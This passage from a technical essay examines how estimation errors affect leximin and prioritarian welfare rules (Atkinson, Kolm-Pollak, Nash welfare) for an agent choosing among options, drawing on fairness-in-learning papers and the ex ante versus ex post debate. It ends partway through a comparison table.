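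With the larger noise used earlier, a standard deviation of 2, C has the higher estimated minimum only slightly more than half the time.

### Treating near-equal values as ties

An obvious remedy is to count two utilities as equal when they differ by no more than some tolerance. Take a tolerance of 0.5 and three new options for two people:

| Option | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 6 |
| Q | 4.6 | 7 |
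| R | 4.2 | 8 |

The minima of P and Q differ by 0.4, which counts as a tie, so the second-lowest utility decides and Q beats P. R beats Q in the same way. But the minima of P and R differ by 0.8, which is not a tie, so P beats R. Each option loses to another, so none is best. An agent that always moved to the better of two options could go from P to Q to R and back to P forever.

Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* while looking for a usable approximation to leximin. They considered a rule that accepts an option unless another option raises some position in the sorted list by more than the tolerance without lowering any worse-off position by more than the tolerance. They constructed a set of four options from which the rule accepts none. It also accepts none of P, Q and R.

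The agent can avoid the circle by comparing every option with the best one instead of comparing them in pairs. It keeps all options whose minimum is within 0.5 of the highest minimum, then chooses the one with the highest second-lowest utility. From P, Q and R, it keeps P and Q and chooses Q. This method always produces a choice, but the choice can depend on options that the agent rejects. If P is not available, the highest minimum is 4.6, so R is within 0.5 of it and the agent chooses R.

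Rounding has neither defect. If the agent rounds every estimate to the nearest whole number and applies ordinary leximin, the minima become 5, 5 and 4, and Q wins whether or not P is available. But a utility of 4.51 counts as 5 and one of 4.49 counts as 4, so a tiny error can still overturn the choice when it occurs near a rounding threshold instead of near a tie.

### Three groups and two models

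Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) showed in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* that the effects of a small error can spread upwards from one position to the next. They wanted to train a predictive model that is fair to several demographic groups by minimizing the highest group error rate, then the second highest, and so on. This is leximin if a group's utility is the share of its members that the model classifies correctly.

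Their example has three groups and two models. The agent can choose either model or randomize between them with any probabilities. The number $a$ is positive but can be arbitrarily small.

| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second model | $0.5-2a$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each with probability one half | $0.5-a$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With exact information, leximin picks the first model, because any chance of using the second would lower group 1's utility below 0.5, the best possible minimum. Suppose the agent misjudges that best minimum by $a$ and accepts anything down to $0.5-a$. It then raises the second-lowest utility as far as this floor allows, which leads it to the even mixture. A mistake of size $a$ about group 1 therefore raises group 3's error rate from 0 to 0.25.

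The mistake has such a large effect because switching from one model to the other helps group 2 far more than it hurts group 1. If $a$ is 0.001, group 2 gains 250 times as much as group 1 loses. Leximin rules out any loss to the worst-off group, however much the other group gains, so the agent's choice depends on whether it thinks group 1 loses anything at all.

The even mixture may not be a worse outcome. It lowers total utility by only $a$ and moves 0.25 from the best-off group to one that had half as much. A prioritarian would prefer it for any small enough $a$. But the example does show that leximin's choice is unpredictable when the agent has to estimate utilities. Diana and colleagues point out that the exact solution on a sample and the exact solution for the whole population can have completely different error rates.

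An error in one of the utilities can have an even larger effect. Suppose the agent overestimates group 1's utility under the second model by slightly more than $2a$. It then believes that group 1 does slightly better under the second model than the first, so leximin puts nearly all the probability on the second. Group 3's utility drops from 1 to about 0.5, and group 2's rises from 0.5 to about 1. The sorted list of utilities hardly changes, so regret measured from that list would be close to zero, even though group 3 has lost about half its utility.

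### A repaired definition

Diana and colleagues first considered a definition of approximate fairness that requires the value at every position in the sorted list to be within a tolerance $\alpha$ of its value in the exact leximin solution. The first model meets this definition, but an agent that has misjudged the floor very slightly will choose the mixture, which does not.

Their repaired definition goes through the positions in order and, at each one, keeps the models that come within some slack of the best among those kept so far. The slack can be up to $\alpha$ and may differ between models. A model qualifies if, for at least one choice of slacks, it comes within its slack plus $\alpha$ of the best at every position. In the example, the first model qualifies with no slack and the even mixture qualifies with a slack of $a$. The definition accepts the outcomes on both sides of the jump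 between these models, but it does not remove the jump.

For computation, Diana and colleagues use a second version, which limits the sum of the $j$ highest error rates instead of the $j$-th highest alone. Suppose there are two groups, and two models with error rates of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The second-highest error is 0 for each model but 0.25 for an even mixture of them, so a limit on the second-highest error could rule out a mixture of two acceptable models. A limit on the sum of the two highest errors never rules out a mixture of models it accepts, which makes the search much easier. When the tolerance is zero, the two versions agree exactly. Diana and colleagues do not know precisely how the versions are related when the tolerance is above zero.

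They then prove a generalization theorem. Suppose that, with high probability, every model's error rate for every group in the sample is within $\beta$ of its true value. With the same probability, a model that qualifies on the sample with tolerance $\alpha$ also qualifies for the whole population with tolerance

$$\alpha + 2\ell\beta,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of positions that the definition covers. With three groups and $\alpha = \beta = 0.01$, the new tolerance is 0.07. With twenty groups it is 0.41, although for the worst-off group alone the steps of the proof add only $2\beta$. The proof uses nothing about the errors except their size, so the same bound holds for biased estimates if no group's error rate is off by more than $\beta$.

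The theorem guarantees that the model meets the repaired definition. In the three-group example, a model can meet that definition whether its error rate for group 3 is 0 or 0.25, so the theorem does not guarantee that each group fares about as well as under the exact leximin solution.

### What other definitions promise the worst-off

Henzinger and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which an option qualifies if no alternative raises some position by more than the tolerance without lowering a worse-off position. No position is worse off than the lowest, so a qualifying option's minimum is always within the tolerance of the best possible minimum. Exact leximin options always qualify, so at least one option always does.

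They also define "significant" solutions, which an agent finds by using the full tolerance at every step, as in the method that chose Q above. Their example is a choice between utilities of 0 and 1 for two groups and utilities of 0.01 for both. Leximin selects the second option. Someone who considers differences below 0.05 insignificant would prefer the first, which is also the significant solution at that tolerance. The worst-off group's utility is still within the tolerance of the best possible minimum, but the agent is now willing to lower it by up to the full tolerance to benefit other people.

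*Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) examines errors that arise even when the utilities are known exactly. For example, when two people share one unit of a good, leximin gives each 0.5. A common algorithm computes the highest possible minimum, then checks who cannot get more than that while the others still get at least the minimum. If a numerical solver returns 0.49 instead of 0.5, either person could get 0.51 while the other gets 0.49, so the algorithm finds no one who has reached their limit and may never stop.

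In their definition, one option beats another only if it is better by more than the tolerance at some position and at least as good at every lower position. The tolerance applies only to gains, so even a tiny loss at a lower position prevents an option from beating another. Q therefore doesn't beat P, and R doesn't beat Q. P still beats R, so P and Q remain. These comparisons can't form a cycle, but they leave some pairs unranked.

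With a fixed tolerance, this accepts the same options as the trade-off definition, but Hartman and colleagues also allow proportional errors. Suppose three options have sorted utilities (2, 20, 30), (1, 40, 60) and (1, 10, 15). Exact leximin picks the first. If the agent accepts half of the best value, the second also qualifies, but the third doesn't. The worst-off person is then guaranteed only half of the best possible minimum.

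With a tolerance of 0.5, the definitions give these results for P, Q and R:

| Definition | Largest shortfall of the minimum | Options that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Every position close to the exact solution | 0.5 | P, Q |
| Trade-off (Henzinger), one-sided order (Hartman) | 0.5 | P, Q |
| Significant (Henzinger) | 0.5 | Q |
| Repaired definition (Diana) | 1 | P, Q, R |
| Tolerance for both gains and losses | 0.5 | none |

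The repaired definition allows twice the shortfall because it adds the tolerance to a slack that may be just as large.

The guarantees in the table assume that the agent applies the definition to true utilities. Henzinger and colleagues show how easily the trade-off definition fails otherwise. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and option A gives two groups utilities of 0.1 and 0.2, option B gives them 0.1001 and 0.8, and option C gives them 0.11 and 0.2. A doesn't qualify, because B is better for both groups. But if the agent underestimates the 0.1001 by 0.0002, B appears slightly worse than A for the worst-off group, and A qualifies. An error one-fiftieth the size of the tolerance can therefore lead the agent to accept an option that is worse for everyone than another available option.

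The significant solutions are somewhat less sensitive to errors. If no estimate is off by more than $\delta$, an option that is significant on the estimates is also significant on the true utilities, with slacks that vary between $2\delta$ below and $2\delta$ above the intended tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 and errors of up to 0.1, the slacks lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The guarantee for the minimum also weakens gradually under all these definitions, by at most $2\delta$.

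### When do small errors stay small?

Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, ask which sets of options allow an approximate search to end up close to the leximin solution. The search first finds an option whose lowest utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible. Among options with at least that lowest utility, it then finds one whose second-lowest utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible, and so on. They call a set of options stable if a small enough $\varepsilon$ brings the utility at every position, from lowest to highest, as close as we like to its value in the leximin solution, or above it.

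Every convex polytope is stable. A convex polytope is the set of all mixtures of finitely many points, so any finite menu becomes one if the agent can randomize over its options and cares about expected utilities. The mixtures of the two models above form such a set. For a fixed $a$, group 3 loses at most $\delta/(4a)$ when the floor is lowered by $\delta$, if $\delta \le a$. If $a$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.001, group 3 loses 0.025. It loses 0.25 only if the error is as large as $a$. Diana and colleagues had shown that for every size of error, there is some set of options on which an error of that size does great damage. Abernethy and colleagues went further and found single sets on which every error does great damage, however small it is.

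One of these sets is convex but has a curved boundary. It contains the utilities $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ with $x_1$ between $-1$ and 0, $x_2$ and $x_3$ between 0 and 1, and

$$x_1(x_3 - 1) \geq x_2^2.$$

The leximin solution is $(0, 0, 1)$, but for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, the approximate method may return $(-\varepsilon^2, \varepsilon/2, 3/4)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first person loses 0.0001, the second gains 0.005, and the third drops from 1 to 0.75. The second person's gain is $1/(2\varepsilon)$ times the first person's loss, a ratio that grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A polytope's flat faces limit how favourable such trades can become.

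Abernethy and colleagues connect stability to a second way of finding a leximin solution, which is to minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-c\,u_i(x)}$$

for a large $c$. This is the Kolm-Pollak rule with $\alpha = c$, a smooth substitute for leximin that doesn't need exact ties. When $c$ is large, the lowest utility dominates the sum. Among options with the same lowest utility, the second-lowest dominates what is left. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the minimizer approaches the leximin solution as $c$ grows, provided that the set of options is stable.

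Without stability, minimizing the sum of exponentials may never lead to the leximin solution. In one of the paper's examples, leximin gives 1 to one person and 0 to everybody else. The alternatives take a little from one person at 0 and give half as much to each of at least six others at 0, while the person at 1 drops to 0.5. For every $c$ of 2 or more, some such alternative has a smaller sum of exponentials than the leximin solution, because the gains to the six or more people outweigh the loss to the one who falls below 0.

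Even with stability, only the two lowest positions are sure to converge quickly. For $n$ people, neither is more than $(\ln n)/c$ below its leximin value, and this holds for unstable sets too. With $c = 10$, the bound is 0.14 for four people and 0.69 for a thousand. From the third position upwards, convergence can be arbitrarily slow, even if the options are just the mixtures of two points. If the points are $(0.001, 0.001, 1)$ and $(0, 2/3, 2/3)$, leximin picks the first, but the sum of exponentials picks the second until $c$ reaches about 8.7. Many people who care about the worse off would also choose the second point here, since it gives one person 0.001 less than the first does and another person about 0.67 more.

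Definitions also differ on which solutions count as close to leximin. Abernethy and colleagues describe three options, whose sorted utilities we can set at (1, 1, 10), (0.9, 0.9, 9.9) and (0.9, 5, 5). The first is the leximin solution. With a tolerance of 0.1, the second option is close by their measure, because no position is more than 0.1 too low, but the third is not, because its highest utility is 5 too low. By Hartman and colleagues' definition, the third is close and the second is not. Their definition seems better for anyone drawn to leximin, since the worst-off person gets 0.9 in both options and the second worst-off gets more in the third.

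### Menus with clear gaps

Stability in this sense applies when the agent knows the options' utilities but searches among them imprecisely. The menu of A, B and C is stable. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the search may start from B, but it always moves to C at the second step. If the agent has only estimates, noise breaks the tie between B and C before the search begins, so even a perfect search will often end at B.

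A finite menu does help if the gaps between its utilities are large compared with the errors. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within $\delta$ of the true utility, every position in the sorted list is also within $\delta$ of its true value. If two options have equal utilities at a position, their estimates there are therefore at most $2\delta$ apart, and if their utilities differ by more than $4\delta$, their estimates are more than $2\delta$ apart. So if the options' utilities at each position are always either equal or more than $4\delta$ apart, an agent that treats differences of up to $2\delta$ as ties will reproduce the true leximin ranking, with no circles.

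In the running example, the smallest such gap is 1, so every error must be below 0.25. If the error in a single estimate has a standard deviation of 2, the agent would have to average more than 500 independent estimates of each utility to have a 95% chance that all twelve errors are that small. Ruling out A takes far fewer estimates. Its minimum is 4 below the others', so errors below 2 are harmless, and nine estimates of each utility are enough for the same 95% chance.

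With a single estimate of each utility, a tolerance can do more harm than good. A tolerance of 2.5 would treat the minima of B and C as tied about three quarters of the time. But B's estimated minimum is only about 2.5 above A's on average, so the agent would often treat those two as tied too, and A usually wins on the second-lowest utility. The chance that A beats B rises from 16% to nearly half. The agent would risk Ana losing 4 units to avoid an error of one unit at the second-lowest place.

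The agent has a better remedy when it knows why two options are tied. If it knows, for example, that the choice between B and C makes no difference to Ana, it can estimate her utility once and use that number for both options. If the noise is small and Ben's estimate under B is above hers, the minima are equal and C wins on the second-lowest utility. If Ben's estimate is below hers, B has the lower minimum, so C wins on that comparison alone. This removes the one-in-three chance of choosing B, even though the agent's estimate of Ana's utility is no more accurate.

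Setting a tolerance for near-ties is harder when the agent is dividing a budget or choosing the parameters of a model. The options then form a continuum, so no gap separates differences small enough to ignore from those that matter. Small changes also affect nearly everyone, and some may barely harm the worst-off person while moving a great deal between other people. Even an agent with very good estimates may then be unable to tell which option leximin favors.

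## How do errors pass through prioritarian weights?

A tiny error can change leximin's choice because the rule depends on exact ties. Prioritarian rules don't have this problem. If the agent estimates Ana's utility under C as 4.999 instead of 5, the sum of logarithms falls by 0.0002 and C still ranks first. But a prioritarian rule transforms each utility before adding it, which magnifies errors about people who are badly off and turns noise that averages to zero into a bias.

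Both effects appear in the standard approximation for a small error $e_i$:

$$g(u_i + e_i) \approx g(u_i) + g'(u_i)\,e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(u_i)\,e_i^2.$$

The slope $g'$ multiplies the error itself. The curvature $g''$, which is negative when $g$ is concave, multiplies the square of the error.

### Errors about people who are badly off

The logarithm has slope $1/u$ at utility $u$. Under option A, Ana has utility 1 and Chloe has 9, so a small error in Ana's utility changes the total nine times as much as an equal error in Chloe's. Real gains are weighted in the same ratio, because the logarithm applies to the estimated utility whether or not it is correct.

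To compare this with other rules, we can ask how much the error changes the equally distributed equivalent $E$. For a small error, the answer is

$$\frac{g'(u_i)}{n\,g'(E)}\,e_i.$$

For the geometric mean, the equivalent under the sum of logarithms, the factor in front of $e_i$ is 1.26 for Ana and 0.14 for Chloe. For the average it is 0.25 for everyone, and for the minimum it is 1 for Ana and 0 for the others. An error in Ana's utility therefore changes the geometric mean more than the minimum, even though maximin gives her absolute priority. The minimum is Ana's utility, so a 10% error in her utility changes it by 0.1. The same error changes the geometric mean by only about 2.5%, but the geometric mean is 5.05, so the change is 0.13.

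The differences are larger if the agent reads Ana's utility under A as 0.1 instead of 1:

| Rule | A's equivalent with Ana at 1 | With Ana at 0.1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.75 | 6.53 | 0.23 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 0.5$ | 6.04 | 5.23 | 0.81 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 1$ (geometric mean) | 5.05 | 2.84 | 2.21 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 1.5$ | 3.92 | 0.91 | 3.01 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 2$ | 2.97 | 0.39 | 2.58 |
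| Atkinson, $\eta = 3$ | 1.96 | 0.20 | 1.76 |
| Kolm-Pollak, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.38 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The rule that gives the most priority to the worst off does not have the largest fall. The largest fall also doesn't lead to a wrong choice, because A already ranked last under every rule with $\eta \geq 1$. Only the agent with $\eta = 0.5$ changes its choice. It should choose A but now prefers C, whose equivalent is 5.74, so the group loses 0.30.

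### Why fragility peaks in the middle

The Lipschitz constant limits how far errors in the utilities can move the equivalent. It is 1 for the average, the minimum and every Kolm-Pollak rule. If no estimate is off by more than $d$, the estimated equivalent lies between what it would be if everyone's utility were too low by $d$ and what it would be if everyone's were too high by $d$. Under a Kolm-Pollak rule, adding $d$ to everyone's utility adds exactly $d$ to the equivalent, so the estimated equivalent is within $d$ of the true one for any $\alpha$, however much priority it gives to the worst off.

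The argument fails for the Atkinson rules, because adding the same amount to everyone can raise their equivalent by more than that amount. If everyone's error is small and equal to $e$, the equivalent changes by

$$\frac{e}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{E}{u_i}\right)^{\eta}.$$

For $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the equivalent $E$ stays above zero when one person's utility $u_i$ falls to zero and the others' do not. The ratio $E/u_i$ then grows without bound, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant. At $\eta = 1$, $E$ falls to zero too, but so much more slowly than $u_i$ that the ratio still grows without bound.

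When $\eta$ is above 1, the ratio is bounded. Let $p = 1 - \eta$, which is negative. By the definition of the equivalent, the numbers $(E/u_i)^{|p|}$ average 1. They are all positive, so each is at most $n$, and each ratio $E/u_i$ is at most $n^{1/|p|}$. Since $\eta = |p| + 1$, each term in the sum is $(E/u_i)^{|p|}$ times $E/u_i$, so the average of these terms is also at most $n^{1/|p|}$. The average gets arbitrarily close to this bound when one person is near zero and everybody else is far better off.

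The next table gives the constants for 100 people. It also shows how much the equivalent rises if 99 people have a utility of 10 and the agent estimates the last person's utility as 0.01 when it is actually 0.

| Rule | Lipschitz constant | Rise in the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 0.5$ | unbounded | 0.006 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 1$ | unbounded | 9.33 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 2$ ($p = -1$) | 100 | 0.91 |
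| Atkinson, $\eta = 3$ ($p = -2$) | 10 | 0.10 |
| Atkinson, $\eta = 11$ ($p = -10$) | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| Kolm-Pollak, $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.01 |

At $\eta = 1$, an error of 0.01 about one person in a hundred can move the group's estimated welfare across nearly the whole scale. At $\eta = 0.5$, the same error moves it by less than 0.01, although the constant is also unbounded. An unbounded constant means that some situations greatly magnify errors, but at $\eta = 0.5$ this happens only when one person's utility is extremely close to zero.

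These results match the literature. Cousins (2021) proves that the constant is 1 for power means with an exponent of 1 or more, and notes that no such constant exists for exponents from 0 up to but not including 1. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2024) covers negative exponents for groups of different sizes, replacing $1/n$ with the smallest group's share of the population. If that group makes up 1% of the population, the constant is therefore 100 at $\eta = 2$, however many people belong to the group.

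The problem arises only when utilities are near zero. If the agent knows that everyone's utility is between 1 and 10, and keeps its estimates in that range, the constant for the geometric mean is below 1.9 for a group of any size. The position of zero therefore affects both how much priority an Atkinson rule gives people and how accurately the agent has to measure their utilities.

### Estimating Nash welfare

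Computer scientists often use the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, so several of them have studied how hard it is to estimate. In one of Cousins's examples, two groups have equal weight. Everyone in the first group has a utility of 1. In the second, a share $q$ have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, so the geometric mean of the two groups' average utilities is $\sqrt{q}$.

Suppose a planner samples the second group and finds only zeros. The share $q$ could be 0 or 1%. The average of the two groups barely differs between these cases, at 0.5 and 0.505, but the geometric mean is 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If $q$ is 1%, the planner needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of finding a member with a utility of 1. For the average to differ by 0.1, $q$ would have to be 20%, and 14 samples would usually be enough to find such a member.

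Small groups make this worse. If the second group has only a tenth of the total weight, Nash welfare is $q^{0.1}$, which is still 0.25 when only one member in a million has a utility of 1. Distinguishing this value from 0 takes about three million samples. As the group's weight shrinks, the required number of samples grows without limit.

*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) finds a similar difficulty for an agent that repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns from noisy results. In the hardest case, everyone but one person gets a utility of 1 from every option. That person gets exactly 0 from every option but one, and only slightly more from that one. With $N$ people and $T$ rounds, total regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{(N-1)/N}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this bound over 10,000 rounds is 1,000 for four people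 and about 9,100 for a hundred, at which point the agent has learned almost nothing.

By contrast, *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022) uses the Lipschitz continuity of Nash welfare to achieve regret that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds. The two results are compatible because the second defines Nash welfare as the product of utilities, without taking the root. The product ranks options in the same order as its root, and if the utilities of $n$ people lie between 0 and 1, it can change by at most $n$ times the largest error. For four people, products of 0 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0001, but their fourth roots differ by 0.1.

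Cousins has a good reason for keeping the root, even though the fragility might seem to be an artefact of it. The root expresses the group's welfare in the same units as each person's utility, whereas a guarantee that the product is right to within 0.0001 doesn't tell us how much welfare is at stake. The geometric mean implies that raising one person from 0 to 0.0001, while three others stay at 1, is as good as raising all four from 0 to 0.1. If this seems absurd, that is an objection to the geometric mean itself.

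### Measuring harm instead

Cousins proposes to avoid the instability by measuring how badly off people are. Each person has a harm $h_i$, and the agent minimizes a power mean of the harms with an exponent of at least 1. An exponent of 1 gives the average harm, and as the exponent grows, the mean approaches the greatest harm. Every such mean has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so estimating the overall harm is essentially no harder than estimating each group's harm.

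In the running example, let each person's harm be the distance of their utility from 10, and take an exponent of 2. The harms under A are 9, 2, 1 and 1, and their power mean is 4.66. The power mean for C is 4.27, so C is better. If the agent estimates Ana's utility under A as 0.1 instead of 1, the power mean of A's harms rises by only 0.44, while the geometric mean of A's utilities falls by 2.21.

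The ranking of A and C depends on the point from which we measure harm. If we measure from 12 instead of 10, A comes out ahead of C, with the order changing at 11.75. Cousins shows that the ranking approaches the utilitarian one as this reference point rises, and calls the choice of reference point "rather arbitrary". Human welfare has no obvious ceiling from which to measure harm. Cousins designed the approach for machine learning, where losses with a natural zero are common, such as the error rate of a classifier, which is 0 when it makes no mistakes.

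Unlike the logarithm, the harm measure also distinguishes most between people near the top of the scale. With harm measured from 10 and an exponent of 2, a small gain for someone at 8 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone at 9, while a gain at 1 counts only nine eighths as much as one at 2. Under the logarithm, the two ratios are swapped. The harm measure is stable because it distinguishes little between people near the bottom, but those are the people prioritarians usually care most about. A Kolm-Pollak rule is just as stable, and its weights differ by the same ratio across a one-unit gap at every level.

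Noise can also affect the harm measure, even when the constant is 1. Cousins trained classifiers to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year by minimizing a power mean of five racial groups' error measures. As the exponent rose from 1 to 32, the models generally overfitted more, because small groups with high errors gained influence. One of those groups made up less than 1% of the population.

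### Noise lowers the estimated value

Suppose now that the noise has mean zero and variance $s^2$. In the approximation at the start of this section, the term with the slope averages to zero, but the term with the curvature does not. On average, noise changes a person's contribution by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(u_i)\,s^2,$$

which is negative. For the logarithm it is $-s^2/(2u_i^2)$. If each estimate is too high or too low by 0.5 with equal probability, the logarithm of a utility of 5 comes out 0.005 too low on average. For Ana's utility of 1 the formula gives 0.125, and the exact figure is 0.144.

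This penalty for poorly known options affects the choice most in large groups, where we might expect noise to matter least. Suppose that a thousand people would each have 5 under one option and 4.95 under another. The agent knows the utilities under the second option exactly, but its estimates for the first have independent normal noise with $s = 1$. This noise lowers the first option's geometric mean to about 4.89 on average. With a thousand people, the estimate is usually close to that, so the agent picks the worse option about 96% of the time. With only one person, comparing logarithms gives the same choice as comparing the estimates themselves, and the agent picks the worse option 48% of the time.

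Under a Kolm-Pollak rule, normal noise with standard deviation $s$ changes the average of $e^{-\alpha \hat u_i}$ exactly as much as lowering the person's utility by $\alpha s^2/2$ would. In a large group with $\alpha = 1$, noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowers an option's equivalent by about 2. If the agent's estimates are equally noisy for every option, this reduction cancels when the options are compared. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for one option and 1 for another, it lowers the first option's equivalent by about 1.5 more than the second's.

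When the errors have a standard deviation of 2, Ana's estimate under A is negative 31% of the time, and a negative number has no logarithm. The agent could replace the estimate with a small positive number, but 0.1 contributes $-2.3$ to the total and 0.001 contributes $-6.9$, so the arbitrary choice of replacement can determine which option the agent picks.

If the agent knows how noisy its estimates are, it can try to remove the bias. Chesher and Schluter (2002), in *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error*, show that the approximate effect of measurement error on many measures of inequality and poverty depends on the variance of the error and on the observed distribution, but not on the exact shape of the error's distribution. In the 2001 working paper, they use this result to calculate corrected measures and illustrate the method with household spending data from Indonesia.

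A simple correction for the sum of logarithms adds $s^2/(2\hat u_i^2)$ to each term. With errors of 0.5 in either direction, this removes nearly all of the bias for a utility of 5. For Ana's utility of 1, it turns a bias of $-0.14$ into one of $+0.13$. The correction is largest when the estimate is too low, so it is unreliable for the people whose estimates most need correcting.

The bias changes direction if the agent uses predictions instead of raw measurements. As in the screening model, good predictions vary less than the true values. Suppose that true utilities in a large group are normally distributed around 5 with a variance of 1, and measurement noise also has a variance of 1. The measurements then have a variance of 2, but the best predictions based on them have a variance of 0.5. The geometric mean is about 4.9 for the true utilities, about 4.8 for the measurements and about 4.95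 for the predictions. An agent with no information that distinguished the people would predict 5 for everyone and see no inequality.

### Priority for expected or final utility?

Whether that last agent makes a mistake depends on what priority is for. Its prediction for each person is that person's expected utility given what the agent knows. *Ex ante* prioritarians give priority to people with low expected utility, so they would apply $g$ to the predictions, exactly as this agent does. *Ex post* prioritarians give priority to people who actually end up badly off. They apply $g$ to each possible final utility and then take the expected value. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an expected value, the two totals are

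$$\sum_i g\big(\mathbb{E}[u_i]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i g(u_i)\Big].$$

The *ex post* total is lower than the *ex ante* total by about $\tfrac{1}{2}|g''|$ times the variance of the agent's uncertainty about each person's utility, summed over people. An *ex post* prioritarian makes this deduction deliberately, because a person may turn out to be worse off than expected, though it resembles the bias from noise. For a utilitarian, the two totals are the same.

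Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the *ex ante* view with a stylized case. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment and a utility of 0.8. The second leaves one child with excellent vision and a utility of 1, and the other with a severe impairment and a utility of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get the better outcome, so each has an expected utility of 0.825 under the second medicine.

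The argument for the second medicine assumes that an option has higher expected utility for a child when a rational guardian, thinking only of that child, would prefer it. Both guardians would prefer the second medicine, so Teresa could tell each child that she did the best she could for them, given what she knew. If she can justify an option in this way to everyone it affects, she should choose it. This reasoning relies on the *ex ante* Pareto principle, which says to choose an option that gives everyone a higher expected utility than any alternative.

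Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's reply runs as follows:

1. If Teresa knew which child would be lucky, she should choose the first medicine, because helping the worse-off child matters more than the slightly larger total.
2. This is true whichever child it is.
3. Teresa therefore knows now that she would choose the first medicine if she had full information.
4. If you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now.
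5. So she should choose the first medicine, although each child has a higher expected utility under the second.

They also question the value of the guardians' agreement. The guardians agree only because they don't know what will happen. With full information, one of them would object to the second medicine, and a better-informed guardian would serve a child better.

The argument is addressed to people who already give the worse off considerable priority, because others would reject its first premise. A utilitarian would reject it, and so would an agent using the logarithm, since the geometric mean of 1 and 0.65 is 0.806. In the Atkinson family, accepting the premise requires $\eta$ to be above about 1.33.

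The fourth premise is harder to deny, and *ex ante* prioritarianism violates it because, as Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) explain in *Fair management of social risk*, a policy that increases inequality in every possible outcome can still look attractive beforehand if everyone has a reasonable chance of winning. Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Harsanyi's theorem assumes that individuals and society all maximize expected utility and that society respects unanimous preferences between risky options. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, so a prioritarian has to give up one of these assumptions. Mongin and Pivato add that when people disagree about the probabilities, the *ex ante* and *ex post* criteria conflict even for a utilitarian.

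### What can be said for the *ex ante* view

Supporters of the *ex ante* view can appeal to the fairness of equal chances. Suppose the second medicine always favoured Adam. Many people would think this less fair than giving both children an equal chance, yet the *ex post* total is the same. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that if having had a chance matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. Bill's outcome would then be a severe impairment after an even chance of full sight. Teresa can apply the principle of full information to outcomes described this way, but it may then favour the second medicine, depending on how much having had a chance makes up for a bad result.

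*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2010) reports an awkward consequence of giving weight to chances. Once a coin has decided who gets a prize, tossing it again would make the expected utilities equal again, so the agent seems to have a reason to keep tossing forever. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that the agent can take into account that everybody has had their chance after a single toss, and calculate expected utilities only at one relevant time.

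The plausibility of the *ex ante* view also depends on whom the agent works for. In 2009, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms modestly outweighed the benefits. Routine screening would have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for an individual woman should not advise her to do something with a negative expected value for her. But they think public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed. The same distinction applies to an agent choosing for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. The *ex ante* view is more plausible if each of them has hired the agent to look after their own expected interests than if it is distributing something that belongs to nobody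 in particular.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* objects that the principle is not completely defined, because a person's expected utility can depend on how we describe them. "Adam" has an expected utility of 0.825 under the second medicine, but "the child who will be unlucky" has 0.65. On the reading that the paper finds more promising, an option is better for everyone only if it is better for them however we describe them. If descriptions like "the child who will be unlucky" count, the second medicine fails this test and the conflict with *ex post* priority disappears.

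### What the agent should compute

The full-information argument doesn't settle the choice when only one person is affected. If only Adam needs treatment, the second medicine is better for him in one case and worse in the other, so Teresa can't know what she would choose with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it reasonable for her to follow his expected utility and take the risk. An agent using the *ex post* total with $\eta = 2$ would refuse the risk, even though it would improve Adam's prospects and affect nobody else.

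Fleurbaey and Zuber offer a way to avoid this. For each possible state of the world, the agent first replaces the distribution of utilities with the equally distributed equivalent. It then evaluates the resulting gamble, in which everyone always has the same utility. If utilities also measure how people value risks, this means choosing the option with the highest expected equivalent. With $\eta = 2$, the three methods compare as follows, where the first medicine always scores 0.8:

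| Method | Second medicine, two children | Second medicine, Adam alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante* total, as an equivalent | 0.825 (choose it) | 0.825 (choose it) |
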